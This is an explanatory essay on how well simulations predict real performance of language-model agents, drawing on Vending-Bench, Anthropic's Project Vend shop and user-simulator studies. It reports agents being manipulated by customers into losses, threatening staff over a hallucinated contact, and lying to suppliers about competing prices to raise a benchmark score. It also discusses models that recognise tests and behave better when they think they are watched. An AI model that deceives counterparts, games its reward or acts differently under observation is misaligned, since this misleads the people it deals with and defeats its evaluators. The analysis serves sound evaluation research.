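Developers also use simulators to test language-model agents. These programs repeatedly send a language model its instructions and recent history, then carry out whatever action the model writes, such as sending an email. In 2025, the evaluation company Andon Labs had several models run a simulated vending machine. It then helped Anthropic put a Claude model in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The best simulated runs made money, but the office shop lost money, partly because its customers, unlike the simulated ones, could talk to the agent and persuaded it to accept bad deals.

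### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day. The agent had to find wholesalers through a search engine, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, and a second agent did the physical work, such as restocking.

The simulator used a formula to represent customers. For each product, GPT-4o supplied a reference price, normal daily sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. An elasticity of −2, for example, means that a price 10% above the reference cuts sales by 20%. The simulator then adjusted sales for the day, season, weather and choice of products, and added random noise.

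Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs. One person who tried the task for five hours reached $844. But Claude's worst run ended at $476 with no sales, and every model had runs that went badly wrong.

Most of these failures began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived on the morning of its expected date, tried to restock the machine and got an error. Waiting until later in the day would have solved the problem. Instead, one Claude agent declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused the failures. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17.

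### The shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a real shop that an agent nicknamed Claudius ran for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The setup differed from the simulation in many ways.

| | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Model | nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
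| Customers | sales formula | Anthropic employees, who could message the agent |
| Wholesalers | GPT-4o | Andon Labs staff |
| Physical work | second agent | Andon Labs staff |
| Runs | five per model | one |

The difference in profit therefore does not measure a performance gap. Anthropic did not train Claude to run shops, so this was not zero-shot transfer of a policy learned in the simulator. The comparison is closer to Kadian and colleagues' study of the Habitat Challenge, in which they tested whether performance in simulation predicts real performance.

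One kind of failure did occur first in simulation and then in the office. In both, one false assumption led to a series of increasingly strange actions. On March 31, 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

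The simulation did not reveal the failures that came from conversation. Employees persuaded Claudius to hand out discount codes and give away goods, including a tungsten cube. Claudius also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. After one of them questioned this, it announced the end of discount codes, but brought them back within days. A light-hearted request for a tungsten cube started a fashion for metal cubes, and the shop's steepest loss came when Claudius bought many of them to sell for less than it had paid.

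Conversation also helped the shop. Claudius set up a pre-order service for unusual items after an employee suggested it. In Vending-Bench, an agent that had stopped working received only an automatic message telling it to continue.

### What changed in later versions

Anthropic's account of the second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), reports that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Anthropic had switched Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also instructed it to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and considers this one of the most effective changes.

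Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite this agent. The experiment can't separate the effects of the model, tools and instructions. Customer behavior had also changed, because many employees had tired of pressing for deals.

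Some people had moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to agree until someone told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive.

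Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and ran out of money.

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to improve the simulator, much as OpenAI's engineers added a missing tendon to their simulated hand. *Vending-Bench 2* has suppliers that overcharge or switch goods, late deliveries, and customers who demand refunds, but sales still follow a formula. On the benchmark's leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns $500 into an average of $15,515 in a simulated year.

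The company's real businesses have done much worse. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk named after the benchmark, Petersson (2026) reports that a Stockholm café run by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 6,000 (currency unstated) over a few months. GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better, but under different conditions, since Gemini had run the café during the publicity around its opening. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarizes a reporter's visit to another of the company's shops, which had no customers and was losing money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which lets models start their own online businesses, lists 15 businesses that have all lost money and have made 12 sales in total.

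Vending-Bench's formula supplies customers to any machine with reasonable goods and prices, whereas a real shop has to attract them. These results suggest that this difference matters, although a café or a new online business is also harder to run than a vending machine, and many new businesses lose money at first.

### Simulated users and simulated physics

When simulated customers can talk, a language model usually plays them, which creates a new reality gap. Two studies measured this gap with τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, and a program then checks whether the agent made the right changes to a database.

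Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) borrowed the term "Sim2Real gap" from robotics in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier. They supplied more information at once, complained less and were more polite than people. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

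Simulated users can also make a task look too hard. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of simulated success from 0% to 100%. They then gave the tasks to people in four countries and calculated the average error across levels:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\big|\,s_i^{\text{human}}-s_i^{\text{sim}}\,\big|$$

Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of human attempts at that level. The overall success rates were similar, at 50% with simulated users and 45.2% with Americans, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The average error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39% of the time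 with people.

Part of the first difference probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent with a 20% chance of success fails five attempts in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks rated 0% probably had a true success rate above 0%. This does not explain the drop from 60% to 39%, though that figure comes from only three tasks.

The simulator was also more accurate for some groups than others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second.

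An engineer could vary the simulated users, as domain randomization varies friction. Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76% when they changed only the model that played the customer. But this does not remove errors that all the models share, such as being too polite. SPiDR has the same limitation when all of its simulated robots leave out the same delay.

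### Loopholes in the simulator and the reward

Habitat's robots learned to slide along walls because the simulator allowed it and the reward favoured it. In Vending-Bench 2, agents are told that they will be judged only on their final bank balance, and several models lie to raise it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda, then told a second supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that false price.

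The simulator may make lying too profitable, since a real wholesaler might ask for an invoice or stop dealing with a customer who lies. But lying about a competing offer can also work in the real world, unlike sliding along a wall. The objective is therefore also flawed, as it was when Smith and colleagues' quadruped learned to dive forward. Andon Labs reports that the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so a high score did not require lying.

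A navigation policy finds these loopholes over millions of training steps, whereas a language model can work one out from its instructions during a single run.

Automatic scoring can be wrong as well. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people rated as successful 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench had scored as failures, and rated as failures or only partly successful 33% of those it had scored as successes. The human ratings are imperfect too, since a customer may be pleased with an agent that broke the shop's rules. Still, training on the automatic score alone would reward some conversations that customers found unsatisfactory.

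### Narrow training and what carries over

A robot policy can fail when the real robot falls outside the range randomized in training. Anthropic suggests that Claudius failed for a similar reason: its training had rewarded helpfulness to users, so it treated customers more like friends than like people buying from a business.

Training on business tasks might help, but the evidence is ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.8 scored much lower on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7. Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic removing a part of training meant to develop business skills. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that, at its highest effort setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 therefore had to condense its history more than twice as often, which could also have lowered its score.

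Better evidence comes from experiments that deliberately changed the training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Although giving advice is a different task from acting, this training cut the models' own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

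The last result resembles overfitting to one simulator. The success of the ethical advice is harder to explain with domain randomization, whose guarantees hold only if the real system resembles at least one of the training simulators. The models seem to have learned something general enough to apply in a different kind of situation.

Such transfer is not yet reliable. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both accounts come from Anthropic, and both can be true if transfer depends heavily on what the training contains.

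### Social situations have no agreed parameters

An engineer who is unsure about friction can draw it from a range that probably includes the real value, but nobody has a comparable set of parameters for conversations. A simulator can vary a customer's politeness, dialect or patience, but varying these would not produce an onion contract or a disputed election for chief executive.

Features of conversation are also hard to adjust separately. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulated user's instructions to correct the differences they had found. Some of the simulated user's features became more human, but its overall score for similarity to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

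Robot simulators have unmodeled factors too, such as the tall grass that Jenelten and colleagues' bicycle robot mistook for a wall. But the laws of physics limit what can happen to a wheel, and engineers know what most of the relevant quantities are, even when they can't measure them. Customers, by contrast, can invent a new request after seeing how the agent handled the last one.

### Recognizing a test

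A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is in a simulation. In one of Petersson's examples, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a defective item because the customer was simulated and so could not be harmed. A model could also behave better in a test than in real use if it infers that someone is checking.

Suppose a model recognizes a fraction $q$ of tests, and misbehaves at rate $m_1$ when it recognizes one and $m_2$ when it does not. The measured rate is

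$$q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_2$$

With $q=0.9$, $m_1=2\%$ and $m_2=10\%$, testers measure a misbehavior rate of 2.8%, although the model misbehaves 10% of the time when it takes a situation to be real. Running more tests of the same kind makes the 2.8% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 10%.

This problem does not arise with a walking policy. A policy with memory may walk differently in simulation and in reality because the floors differ, but nothing in its training represents the idea that a simulated fall is harmless.

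Andon Labs tries to make tests harder to recognize by copying a real business, with the agent's full history, and simulating only what happens next. Tiboni and colleagues' DROPO also starts its simulations from recorded states of a real robot. Petersson reports that agents in these copies show far fewer signs of recognizing a simulation, especially in the first few exchanges. When he asked the agents in a copied shop whether they were in a simulation, their reply described a real shop. This is weak evidence, since a model's answer may not reveal everything that affects its behaviour.

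### Failures that are hard to see or repeat

An agent's mistake can look like competent work, which makes it harder to notice than a robot's fall. When asked to justify the Stockholm café's opening hours, GPT-5.5 replied that they were ideal because there were no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at other times. A lie to a supplier also goes unnoticed unless someone compares the email with the prices the agent paid.

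A radio station run by Gemini once played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener requested it. A single incident could not establish how often this would happen, so Andon Labs copied the station and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in more than half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it, but with only 25 trials each, their true rates could plausibly be as high as 11%.

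Agents are in one respect easier to study than robots, because they leave a written record of their messages and actions, and engineers can restart them from an exact copy of an earlier state. Engineers cannot restore a physical robot and its surroundings as exactly, for example to the second before a bicycle robot slipped on gravel.

### The case for broad pretraining

Defenders of language models can reply that pretraining already does what randomization is meant to do. A model that has read much of the internet has encountered bargaining, jokes, fraud and commercial law in far more forms than any robot simulator could generate. Claudius's performance partly supports this argument. Without training as a shopkeeper, it found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk and refused requests for dangerous goods. Later Claude models, also without special training, ran the shop better, though they had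 better tools.

But a model may not act on the information it has about a situation. In some of the radio trials, Gemini mentioned the song's history and the need for care in its written reasoning, then played the song anyway. Pretraining exposes a model to accounts of how people acted, whereas a robot in a simulator practises its own actions and receives a reward for the results.

Anthropic's employees also tested Claudius harder than ordinary shoppers would have, because many of them tried to make it misbehave. Their efforts resembled the adversarial attacks that made otherwise reliable walking robots fall. The shop might have lost less money with less mischievous customers, but anyone running a shop open to the public has to expect some customers to look for its weaknesses.
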